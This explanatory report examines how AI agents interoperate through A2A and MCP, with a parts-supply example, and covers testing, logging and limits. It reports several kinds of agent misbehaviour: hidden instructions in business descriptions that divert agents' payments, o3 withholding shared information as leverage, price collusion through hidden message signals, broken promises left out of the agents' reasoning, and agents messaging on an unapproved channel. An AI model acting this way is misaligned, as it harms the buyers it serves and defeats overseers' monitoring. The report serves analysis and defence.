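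### A market with one protocol and many agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants or building contractors. All the agents used the same protocol to search, send messages, make offers and pay. When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

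Results were worse when the agents had to search for themselves. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. That does no harm when all the offers are equally good, but it rewards a supplier for promising 500 parts before checking its stock, since a supplier that checks first could lose the order.

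Some businesses in the simulation advertised fake awards, invented reviews or hid instructions for the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable. Hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Better models seem to reduce this problem more than a better message format would, because the false descriptions were valid text in a free-text field like the one in an A2A agent card.

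### Agents that withhold help that costs nothing

A supplier's sales agent could unintentionally overstate the supplier's capacity if the warehouse's agent never sends it the right figure. Both agents work for the same company, so the incentives in the payoff table can't explain such a failure. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents share information when they have no reason to withhold it.

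In one experiment, ten copies of the same model played a game of 20 rounds. Each agent started with some of 100 pieces of information and had tasks that required pieces held by others. A public directory showed who held what, and agents could send a piece at no cost and keep their own copy. The researchers told all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that asked for every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks on average.

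The researchers then automated the requests and the replies separately. A low score with automated requests suggests that agents fail to share. A low score with automated replies suggests that they fail to ask for what they need or to submit finished work. The table shows each score as a percentage of the simple program's result, for six of the eight models.

| Model | Requests automated | Replies automated | Normal game |
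|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 89.2% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7% | 80.3% | 64.7% |
| o3-mini | 17.2% | 92.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.6% | 95.3% | 38.6% |
| o3 | 15.2% | 94.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.1% | 14.4% | 5.8% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the task, since it reached 94.9% once the software answered its requests. Its private notes suggest it treated information as something to trade. It called one piece "a great bargaining chip", and 39.3% of its notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such notes.

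Yadav and colleagues give the same explanation for o3-mini, but the evidence is less consistent. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests. Its score fell by about two thirds when the software made the requests instead, which a fixed unwillingness to share wouldn't explain. It may have shared more readily in exchanges it had started, or handled many automatic requests badly.

The paper's title also suggests a stronger pattern than its results support. The weaker o3-mini did much better than o3 in the normal game, but across all eight models, general ability had almost no relationship to the group's score. The models are also old by late 2026 standards. The experiment does show that a shared instruction and a free channel are not enough to make every capable model cooperate.

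Two small changes improved the results. The first was to give agents explicit rules telling them to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks immediately. The second was to pay the sender a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece shared. The rules doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%, while the bonus nearly tripled o3's. A specification could include the rules, but it would normally leave payments to whoever runs the agents. Even with the bonus, o3 reached only about half of the simple program's result.

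### A channel that sellers can use against buyers

Cooperation is harmful when rival suppliers use it to fix prices. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of failure collusion. Suppose two suppliers each make a part for $8 and sell 500 a week at an agreed price of $12, so each earns $2,000 a week. If one secretly cuts its price to $11.90 and wins all the customers, it earns $3,900 a week until its rival responds.

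A supplier that cuts its price makes an extra $1,900 in profit if its rival takes a week to notice. If the rival's agent checks prices every hour of a 40-hour week, the extra profit is less than $50, and a price war may follow. Easily readable prices therefore make an illegal price-fixing agreement more stable, although they also help buyers compare suppliers.

The agreement between the rivals is itself cheap talk, because each gains by promising $12 and charging less. They could make it credible with the same tools that make a supplier's promise credible. Each could place a deposit with an automatic service that pays it to the other if the depositor cuts its price. The service could enforce the agreement without a court, which matters because courts generally don't enforce price-fixing agreements.

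A common protocol may make it easier for rival suppliers' agents to collude, but they could still collude without one, and banning messages between them would not be enough to prevent it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* cites research in which language models that met repeatedly in an auction colluded without an explicit agreement. It also cites earlier evidence that simple pricing programs can learn to collude from their profits alone.

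The same protocol could make explicit collusion easier to prove. Sales managers who agree on a price over lunch may leave no record, while agents that agree on one through A2A exchange messages in a known structure. An auditor with access to the logs could search a hundred suppliers' messages with one program, and signatures would make it hard for a company to deny what its agent sent.

However, messages in a standard format can still carry hidden meanings. The Hanabi agents learned to use an ordinary colour hint as a private instruction, and sales agents could learn to treat a price ending in seven cents as a signal to raise prices. Each quote would be a valid A2A message, and the code could emerge without either company planning it. Tacit collusion leaves even less evidence in the messages, so an auditor would also need data on prices and costs.

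Auditors and rivals don't need the same access. Suppliers could send quotes only to authenticated buyers and keep full records for a regulator. A rival would then find it harder to spot a price cut within the hour, unless it posed as a customer. But buyers would have to request quotes one by one instead of comparing public prices.

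## Whether a common standard makes failures rarer or more widespread

A manufacturer that can order from any supplier through one protocol can switch suppliers when one supplier's agent breaks down, but this helps much less if the same fault stops all the suppliers' agents at once. A common standard removes mismatches between pairs of systems, such as an old client that can't find the address in a new agent card. But a flaw in the standard, or in the code most developers use to follow it, can affect every company in the trade.

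### What correlation does to a backup

Suppose two suppliers' agents each fail on 5% of orders. The manufacturer turns to the second supplier when the first one's agent fails, so it goes without parts only if both fail on the same order. The probability of that is:

```
P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)
```

- `p` is the probability that each agent fails, which is the same for both.
- `ρ` (rho) is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the agents fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.
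- `p²` is the probability that both fail by coincidence.
- `ρp(1 − p)` is the addition that comes from shared causes. The two agents can't fail together more often than either fails alone, so the largest possible addition is p − p², or p(1 − p), and ρ is the share of it that occurs.

If the failures are independent, both agents fail on 0.25% of orders, or one in 400. If the failures have a correlation (ρ) of 0.4, both agents fail on 2.15% of orders, or about one in 47. Each agent still fails on 5% of orders, but when the first fails, the second has a 43% chance of failing too.

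A standard could change both the agents' failure rate and ρ, the correlation between their failures. Suppose it cuts each agent's failure rate from 5% to 2% by removing mismatches, but raises ρ from 0 to 0.4. Both agents would then fail on the same order 0.82% of the time, up from 0.25%. To get back to 0.25% at that correlation, the standard would have to cut each agent's failure rate to about 0.6%.

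Correlation instead makes failure less likely when an order needs both agents to work, as when a sales agent hands it to a carrier's agent. The order fails if either agent does, which happens 9.75% of the time if failures are independent and 7.85% if ρ is 0.4. Shared flaws are therefore most dangerous among companies that serve as each other's backups.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

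Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. This makes a system extremely reliable if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

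Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight versions failed together on two of the tests. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99% confidence.

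Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the common faults came from an ambiguous specification, so clearer wording would probably not have prevented them.

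Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the technique, and three of his former students objected. They argued that students had written small programs without a rigorous development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that their own experiments at UCLA had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They found no sign that the UCLA study their critics preferred had tested for independence. It had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson with 20 other programs.

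The reply is persuasive on independence. Years later, however, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which Lyu, one of the original critics, wrote with Cai and Vouk, still called fault correlation "a debatable topic". Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless. In their experiment, it cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 for one version to 0.00004 for three, about an 18-fold improvement. If versions with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the rate with voting would have been roughly 0.000001, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

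### Different developers, similar mistakes

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Using a different vendor often didn't help, as 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

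The most common mistake was again geometric. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. This error looks more like a shortcut the models shared, although Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. A better specification could have prevented their clearest case of ambiguity, which concerned how to measure an angle.

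Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Most of this gain came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. The other programs averaged about 173 failures each.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 shorter programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

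Language models also tend to make the same mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers adjusted for a shared developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 of them was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

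Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had picked at random. Some of this gap is reasonable, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly at every firm. But if most buyers' agents misjudge a supplier's agent card in the same way, that supplier could lose nearly all its customers.

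The most recent models' errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The table applies the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured to the two suppliers' agents, which each fail on 5% of orders.

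| Models behind the two agents | Correlation of errors | Both agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| One frontier model and one small open model | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 | 2.2% |
| Two frontier models from different developers (average) | 0.42 | 2.2% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 2.9% |

A company gains almost nothing here by taking its second frontier model from a different developer. Pairing a frontier model with a small open one would help a lot if the small models were more accurate, but they were right only about two thirds of the time. A vote among the three leading models was right on 93.3% of the pairs, and a vote among eleven models of both kinds was right on 91.5%.

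These correlations are less certain than they look, partly because an error in the answer key makes all the models that answered correctly appear to fail together. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that the correlation between models from different laboratories on 41 questions fell from 0.43 to 0.21 after a provisional rescoring. The correlations also depend on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. None of these studies measured agents that place or accept orders.

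With three or more suppliers, correlations between pairs are not enough to calculate the risk that all of them fail together. Suppose three agents each fail half the time. In one market, either exactly one agent fails or all three do, and the four cases are equally likely. In another, either none fails or exactly two do, and the four cases are again equally likely. In both markets, any two agents fail independently of each other, but all three fail together 25% of the time in the first and never in the second.

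Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, although their pairwise correlations implied about 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a few errors in the answer key would account for much of the gap. A manufacturer with ten backup suppliers should still be wary of estimating its risk from pairwise correlations.

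### A shared interface with different implementations

The usual proposal for making agents compatible without giving them the same faults is to standardise only the interface. Li, Liu and Yuen (2025), in *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization*, call this a "narrow waist". Their model is the Internet Protocol, a small common core that supports very different networks and applications. Suppliers would agree on the fields and states of an order, and each would build its own agent to handle them.

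This works best when the standard prescribes results and leaves the method open. Knight and Leveson criticised the UCLA study because its 64-page specification dictated algorithms and intermediate values, so the finished programs differed mainly in superficial ways. If an agent standard prescribed each step for calculating free stock, any mistake in those steps would reach every supplier.

Diverse implementations also need a safe response to disagreement. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, because the aircraft could fly safely without it. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs' outputs differed. A supplier could run two models on each order and hold the order if their interpretations differed. But if both models interpreted "by Friday" as the dispatch deadline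 when the buyer meant delivery, the check would miss the error and the order would go through.

Separately written agents may still share most of their code. If one SDK serves 70% of suppliers and three others serve 10% each, two randomly chosen suppliers have a 52% chance of using the same one (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). A bug such as the missing login-token check in MCP's Python SDK can then affect both. Apparently no one has published measurements of how strongly sharing an SDK correlates agents' failures. But more users find a shared SDK's bugs sooner, and a single fix can reach everyone who installs it. A company that writes all its own code will have faults that are more independent of other companies' faults, but it will probably have more of them.

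Systems with different code can still make the same errors if they share a model or use separately developed models that are alike. Similar training data is an obvious possible reason for the likeness, but Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause. They tested whether further training on people's preferences between answers contributed, and found that it slightly lowered the correlation between three small models' errors, from 0.17 to 0.15.

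Diversity also brings back the problems the standard was meant to remove. MCP's ten SDKs left out different rules, and mixed teams coordinated worse than expected in the survival game. Diverse systems make sense for suppliers that replace one another, where diversity protects against a joint failure, and similar systems make sense for agents that have to complete an order together. This is hard to arrange in a market, because the manufacturer's agent has to work with both its main supplier and the backup.

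### How an error passes along a chain

An error can also spread when other agents build on one agent's mistake. Suppose the sales agent reports 620 free parts when 300 belong to other customers. The purchasing agent orders 500, the factory's planning agent schedules a week of production, and a customer's agent receives a delivery date. Every message is valid, and each agent has acted sensibly on what it received.

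If each of d agents in a chain independently makes a mistake with probability p, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^d. With five agents and a 5% error rate, that is 23%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this equals the chain's failure rate only if no agent corrects another's mistake. Otherwise, it is an upper limit.

How many errors get corrected depends on whether the agents notice different ones. If each agent has a 20% chance of spotting a wrong stock figure, five agents that check independently will miss 33% of such errors (0.8^5). If all five run on one model and spot exactly the same errors, they will miss 80%, because the last four checks add nothing. Kim and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they used one model to grade another. The grader marked wrong answers as correct when it shared the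 mistake, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

How far an error spreads also depends on how the agents are connected. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) models agents that can reject, revise or adopt misleading information, with the workflow determining who receives the result. In a single chain, one agent can stop the error by rejecting it. But if the planning agent also gets the stock figure directly from the supplier, it may act on the wrong number even though the purchasing agent rejected it.

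*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the error's origin, with a range of two to eight. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and one of them then acted on it. In one set of runs, invented facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after a median of 8.5, but there were only ten misread observations. Because all 95 runs failed, the study can't show how often agents catch an error in time.

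The agents often had the information they needed to stop. In 90% of the study's runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, the agents failed to use available evidence that contradicted the error. The system detected a problem in 41% of runs, mostly because the directing agent kept a log that flagged loops, but it did not respond effectively.

A common standard could make such chains longer, because it makes each new connection easier to build. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, expect the reach of a single error to grow dramatically as agents connect, though they offer no measurements. Structured messages can also leave out useful doubts. A warehouse clerk might write, "620, but I think some are reserved," while a field such as `"inStock": 620` carries only the number. A standard could add fields for the source and age of a figure,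 which would help a later agent check it, but the Magentic-One runs suggest that many agents would not do so.

### Whether to standardise early

Li and colleagues want a common agent protocol soon, before incompatible designs become too entrenched to replace. They compare the present to the "protocol wars" of the 1970s to 1990s, when rival designs held back computer networks until TCP/IP became widespread. They also worry that developers treat security as an afterthought. In their proposed protocol, LACP, every message carries a signature and a transaction number.

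A prototype rejected a payment message altered after signing, as well as a second copy of a message it had already processed. That duplicate check would have stopped the supplier's agent from booking 1,000 parts instead of 500. A2A leaves this check optional. The security features added about 0.03 milliseconds per message. They made a message of about 2,000 bytes 30% larger and a 51-byte message six times as large.

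These results show that the features add little overhead, but the same researchers built both sides of every exchange and ran them on one machine. LACP also doesn't standardize the content of messages, so an order for parts "by Friday" would arrive with a valid signature but still be ambiguous.

The case for waiting is that an early standard can lock in a poor design. Li and colleagues describe how each new user makes a protocol more valuable to other users, and the same effect makes a bad protocol hard to leave. Their history of mobile phones contains an example. The first generation of cellular networks transmitted calls without encryption, so anyone with a consumer radio scanner could listen. Encryption arrived with the second generation, which replaced the analogue system with a digital one.

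Agent protocols have also changed a lot in a short time. MCP dropped its sessions 20 months after its release, and A2A renamed its task states and rearranged its agent card for version 1.0. If regulators or large buyers had required the earlier designs by name, these improvements would have been slower and more expensive. But each change broke working connections, and would have broken more if it had come a few years later.

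The comparison with TCP/IP doesn't clearly support standardising quickly. TCP/IP had been in use for years when it prevailed over the OSI protocols, which international standards bodies had designed largely before they were put into use. Fragmentation among agents has also eased without an official standard since Li and colleagues wrote their paper. IBM merged its protocol into A2A, and the same foundation now hosts A2A and MCP, though they remain separate protocols.

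The two sides disagree less about which rules to standardize first. Signatures, message identifiers and version numbers are well understood, and one company can't add them alone because the other company's system has to check them. But the meaning of "completed" differs between trades, and a hasty definition could spread the wrong meaning. Mandatory duplicate detection would be a sensible early rule for A2A, since retries are common and few suppliers would want to book the same order twice. The rule would still need testing in every SDK, because MCP's developers missed mandatory rules about as often as optional ones.

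## How joint operation is tested and supervised

A rule that every supplier's agent must detect duplicate orders would protect the manufacturer only if the suppliers' software followed it. Developers can check whether an agent follows the rule before connecting it to another, but some failures appear only when both agents run together, and others only when the agents have a real task. People have to catch the failures that these tests miss while the agents are working.

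### Three kinds of test

A conformance test checks one implementation against a specification. A test program takes the place of the other system and records a pass or fail for each rule. To test the supplier's sales agent, the program might send a message with an invented protocol version and check that the agent returns an error, as A2A requires.

An interoperability test connects two implementations and checks whether messages get through in both directions. Olejniczak ran such a test and found that an old A2A client couldn't connect to a new server by default.

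A behaviour test gives two agents a task and scores the outcome. For the order of 500 parts, testers could simulate a warehouse that holds 620 parts, 300 of them promised to other customers. The sales agent should report that it can supply only 320, early enough for the purchasing agent to buy the rest elsewhere. If the sales agent accepts the whole order, the run fails, even if every message was valid.

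The table applies all three tests to failures that could spoil the order under A2A.

| Failure | Conformance test | Interoperability test | Behaviour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resent order counts twice | Misses it, because duplicate detection is optional | Catches it if the test loses a reply on purpose | Catches it if the test loses a reply on purpose |
| An old client can't read a new agent card | Misses it if each side follows its own version | Catches it | Catches it, but shows only that no order arrived |
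| "qty" instead of "quantity" | Misses it, because A2A accepts any field name in an order | Catches it if the test sends a real order | Catches it |
| "By Friday" means dispatch to one side and arrival to the other | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the score uses the arrival date |
| A hold lapses without a confirmation | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the test runs past the hour |
| The supplier sells the parts to a higher bidder | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the test includes a higher bidder |

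Behaviour tests can detect the widest range of failures, but only those that can occur in the scenarios their designers chose. They also need many runs, because a language model can act differently each time. A pair of agents that fails on 5% of orders has about a 60% chance of passing ten test orders (0.95^10). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 consecutive runs without a failure.

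A failed behaviour test also shows little about the cause. If no parts arrive, the testers have to work out whether the agents misread a date or never connected. Conformance tests are cheap, and a failure shows which rule was broken, so it makes sense to run them first.

### What MCP tests

MCP's maintainers use conformance tests to grade SDKs. Harper and Weinberger (2025) proposed the grades in *SDKs Tiering System* because developers had no standard way to find out which SDK supported which features. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiering System* dates the first tests to January 2026 and the first official tiers to February. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, require a Tier 1 SDK to pass every applicable test and a Tier 2 SDK to pass 80%. Tier 3 has no minimum. An SDK can lose Tier 1 status if a single test fails continuously for four weeks.

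An SDK can have a 100% pass rate without following the whole specification. The rate leaves out experimental features, disputed tests, tests marked as pending or skipped, and any rules that have no test. If the suite covered 150 of the 275 rules that Yang and colleagues counted, an SDK could reach Tier 1 with 125 rules unchecked. The maintainers publish the pass thresholds but apparently not how much of the specification the tests cover.

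A later Specification Enhancement Proposal, SEP-2484, should narrow this gap for new features. The Model Context Protocol maintainers have approved it as final. A feature that changes observable behaviour now needs a test, which its sample implementation must pass, before it can enter the specification. A file beside the test lists every MUST and SHOULD in the feature's proposal, with either a check for that rule or a reason for having none. According to the AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe programme, the July 2026 version of the specification is the first to require such tests.

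The maintainers already required a sample implementation, but a sample proves only that one reading of the specification can work. When tests were added after the feature, they sometimes revealed that two supposedly compliant SDKs disagreed. Writing the test first exposes an unclear rule while it is still easy to reword. If a test conflicts with the specification, the specification prevails, which should stop the tests from becoming a second, unofficial specification.

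The requirement doesn't apply to features that were already final, so older rules may stay untested. Breaking a SHOULD rule produces only a warning, and a MAY rule needs no test. The tool-change notice that the Python SDK omitted was a SHOULD, so the SDK would have kept its tier even if it had failed a test for the notice. The maintainers have invited Yang and colleagues to contribute their tool, which could help with older rules because it searches the code for gaps without needing someone to write a test first.

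An SDK can also pass every test while a server built with it fails, because the supplier's developers add their own code. Hosted tests, which the conference programme also announced, let companies check the clients and servers they run.

### What A2A tests

A2A has one kit for conformance and another for interoperability. A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* separates mandatory from optional requirements and uses the supplier's agent card to choose the tests, so if the card offers streaming, the kit tests streaming. This edition covers version 0.3.0 of the protocol, so it can't show whether an agent follows the rules that changed in version 1.0.

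The A2A Project's interoperability kit, *ITK* (May 2026), uses a single instruction with further instructions nested inside it. The first agent carries out the outer instruction, which tells it which agent to contact next, and passes the rest to that agent. The chain can mix SDKs, protocol versions and all three of A2A's encodings, so one run tests many connections.

Testing each of A2A's six SDKs as a sender to every other takes 30 connections (6 × 5), and in principle a single chain could pass through all 30. But if the third connection fails, the remaining 27 go untested until somebody repairs it or shortens the chain.

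Ghumare calls this kit the closest thing A2A has to a conformance suite, but that overlooks the TCK. The difference matters if all six SDKs misread a rule in the same way, because their messages would still get through and the interoperability test would pass. Only a check against the specification's text would expose the error, and a seventh SDK that followed the text would seem faulty.

Ghumare also recommends that developers start a long task themselves, shut down the client halfway through and check whether the notification still arrives. For the purchasing agent, this test would show whether a crash on Tuesday could block the notification that the supplier has only 320 parts.

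Neither A2A kit seems to have a published coverage figure. UltraSkye claims in *a2a-compliance* that A2A's maintainers found almost no real agents on the web that complied with the specification. That would be a serious problem, but UltraSkye gives no count and is a developer promoting a separate testing tool.

The MCP and A2A test kits check messages and connections, so two agents that interpret "by Friday" differently could pass every test. Someone else has to write and pay for behaviour tests, most naturally the companies that would lose money on a failed order.

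### How many pairs to test

Twenty agents make 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2). If two versions of each are in use, the 40 programs make 780 pairs (40 × 39 / 2). Twenty of these pairs join two versions of the same agent, which may never need to work together. In the parts trade, if ten of the agents are buyers' and ten are suppliers', only 400 of the 780 pairs (20 × 20) match a buyer's agent with a supplier's and so could place an order.

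Running a short automatic check on all 780 pairs is feasible, but a behaviour test with 300 runs per pair would take 234,000 runs. There are two common ways to reduce this number.

A random sample works well for estimating how common failures are. If 39 of the 780 pairs (5%) are faulty, a sample of 60 pairs has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them, but on average it includes only three and misses the other 36. If a single pair is faulty, the sample has only an 8% chance of including it. Testers can do better than random sampling by choosing the pairs that handle the most orders. They can also arrange the 40 programs in 20 pairs so that every program is tested once, which catches any program that fails with all the others.

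Testers can run each program with a few reference partners, which are agents they build and keep unchanged, instead of testing every pair of programs. With five reference partners, 40 programs need 200 tests. The reduction grows as programs are added, because the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of programs. For 200 programs, testers would run 1,000 tests instead of 19,900.

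Two agents can each pass tests with a reference partner and still fail with each other. Suppose the reference buyer confirms every acceptance, and the reference supplier treats every acceptance as final without waiting for confirmation. A sales agent that needs a confirmation passes with the reference buyer, and a purchasing agent that never sends one passes with the reference supplier. When the two agents deal with each other, no confirmation arrives, so the hold expires and the order lapses.

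The testers could prevent this with two reference suppliers, one that needs a confirmation and one that doesn't. Reference partners are therefore most useful when their habits differ, but the testers have to know which habits vary. If companies train their agents to pass with a published set of partners, the agents may learn habits that work only with those partners, as the Hanabi agents did in self-play.

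Test results can become outdated without any visible change. Suppose a vendor updates the language model behind the sales agent, and the new model treats "by Friday" as a dispatch date, while the old one treated it as an arrival date. The agent card, message format and SDK stay the same, and every conformance and interoperability test still passes, but the earlier behaviour tests no longer describe how the agent behaves.

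One model update can affect much of a market. If ten of a market's 20 agents run on the updated model, 145 of the 190 possible pairs include at least one of them. The version number on an agent card would alert buyers to the change if suppliers raised it whenever the model changed. A buyer could also send a few standard test orders every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. This would catch a change in how the agent reads dates if one of the test orders contained an ambiguous date.

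### Following a request across two companies

Once the agents are in use, their logs are the main evidence about a failed order. The table shows what the logs might contain when the sales agent has promised 500 parts but the supplier can deliver only 320.

| System | What its log contains | Identifier in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's purchasing agent | Order sent, acceptance received | A2A task 88 |
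| Supplier's sales agent | Order received, stock looked up, order accepted | A2A task 88 |
| Supplier's stock server | Part B-12 looked up, answer 620 | An MCP request number |

The A2A task number connects the first two logs, but nothing connects them to the stock server's log. If the server answered 50 requests about part B-12 that morning, an investigator can't tell which belonged to this order. Ghumare says this is a common complaint, because developers record A2A and MCP traffic separately. A2A's SDKs offer optional support for OpenTelemetry, a widely used system for recording the steps of a request, and Ghumare advises developers to label each step with the task number from the start. The sales agent would also have to pass the number on with its MCP call.

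A complete trace shows that the server returned 620 and that the agent then accepted the order, but not why the agent treated all 620 parts as available. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 wanted records of agents' reasoning as well as their network traffic. They also noted that an AI system may respond differently to the same input, so investigators can't always reproduce a failure. But the models in Shi and colleagues' games usually broke their promises without acknowledging it in their written reasoning, so records of reasoning may leave out the real cause.

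The manufacturer has no right to read the supplier's logs unless a contract gives it one. It knows that the supplier's side accepted the order and that the goods did not arrive, but the supplier holds the evidence of what went wrong and may prefer not to share it. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, makes a similar argument about security incidents, that federal guidance leaves the affected companies exposed.

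A supplier could also alter its log after a dispute begins. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* lists a tamper-evident record among NIST's recommendations. Each entry in such a record can include a hash of the entry before it, so that changing one entry changes every later hash. The supplier could still recalculate all the later hashes, so the two companies should exchange their latest hash every evening. A log rewritten after that would not match the hash the other company holds.

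Logs also cover only the channels that somebody records. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that one developer's agents had exchanged messages on a message board that nobody had approved. Monitoring a standard channel such as A2A would miss messages sent through other channels that agents may find.

### Limits and stop signals

Limits reduce the damage while a failure is happening, whereas logs help people explain it afterwards. Suppose a fault makes the purchasing agent repeat its $5,000 order every minute. With a spending limit of $10,000 a day, it can place only two orders a day. The limit has to be in the ordering or payment software, because a language model may misinterpret or fail to follow a limit in its instructions. NIST's recommendations also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it tries to do.

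Automatic limits matter because agent failures may develop faster than responders can react, as workshop participants warn in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A buyer and a supplier can each set limits, which protect the company that sets them even if the other has none. A price ceiling in either of the two Amazon sellers' programs would have stopped the fly genetics book's price from rising long before it reached $23 million.

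Stopping an agent is harder once it has dealt with other companies. If the manufacturer shuts down its purchasing agent, the orders the agent has already placed remain in force. Somebody has to list the open tasks at each supplier and cancel them one by one. A2A 1.0 lets a client list its tasks in a particular state, up to 100 at a time, but has no single command to cancel all tasks at every supplier.

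Revoking the agent's credentials stops it from placing new orders, even if it keeps running somewhere else, but also stops it from cancelling existing ones. The manufacturer therefore needs a separate login that an employee can use to cancel orders. Each supplier also needs a contact at the manufacturer in case the supplier's systems detect the problem first.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives the most detailed official advice on stopping agents. It recommends giving agents only the access they need, restricting them to approved network addresses and intended channels, and building ways to block or shut them down quickly. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also describes checks before a restart to confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms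 still work.

These practices are mainly for developers that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They cover actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that break its operator's controls. A sales agent that misreads a date hasn't broken any controls, so these practices don't cover most failures in the parts order.

### Who answers for a failed exchange

When the sales agent promises 500 parts and the supplier delivers 320, the manufacturer will normally complain to the supplier. The supplier may blame the company that built its agent, which may blame the model's developer or the database team. *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, warns of fragmented liability and gaps in audit records when agents deal with one another.

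A specification can help assign blame when one side breaks a mandatory rule. If the purchasing agent sends a message in the wrong format and the sales agent rejects it, the manufacturer's side is at fault. But many failures in the parts order, such as a resent order that was counted twice, broke no rule. The companies need a contract that says who pays in that case, or when one side marks an order "completed" before delivery.

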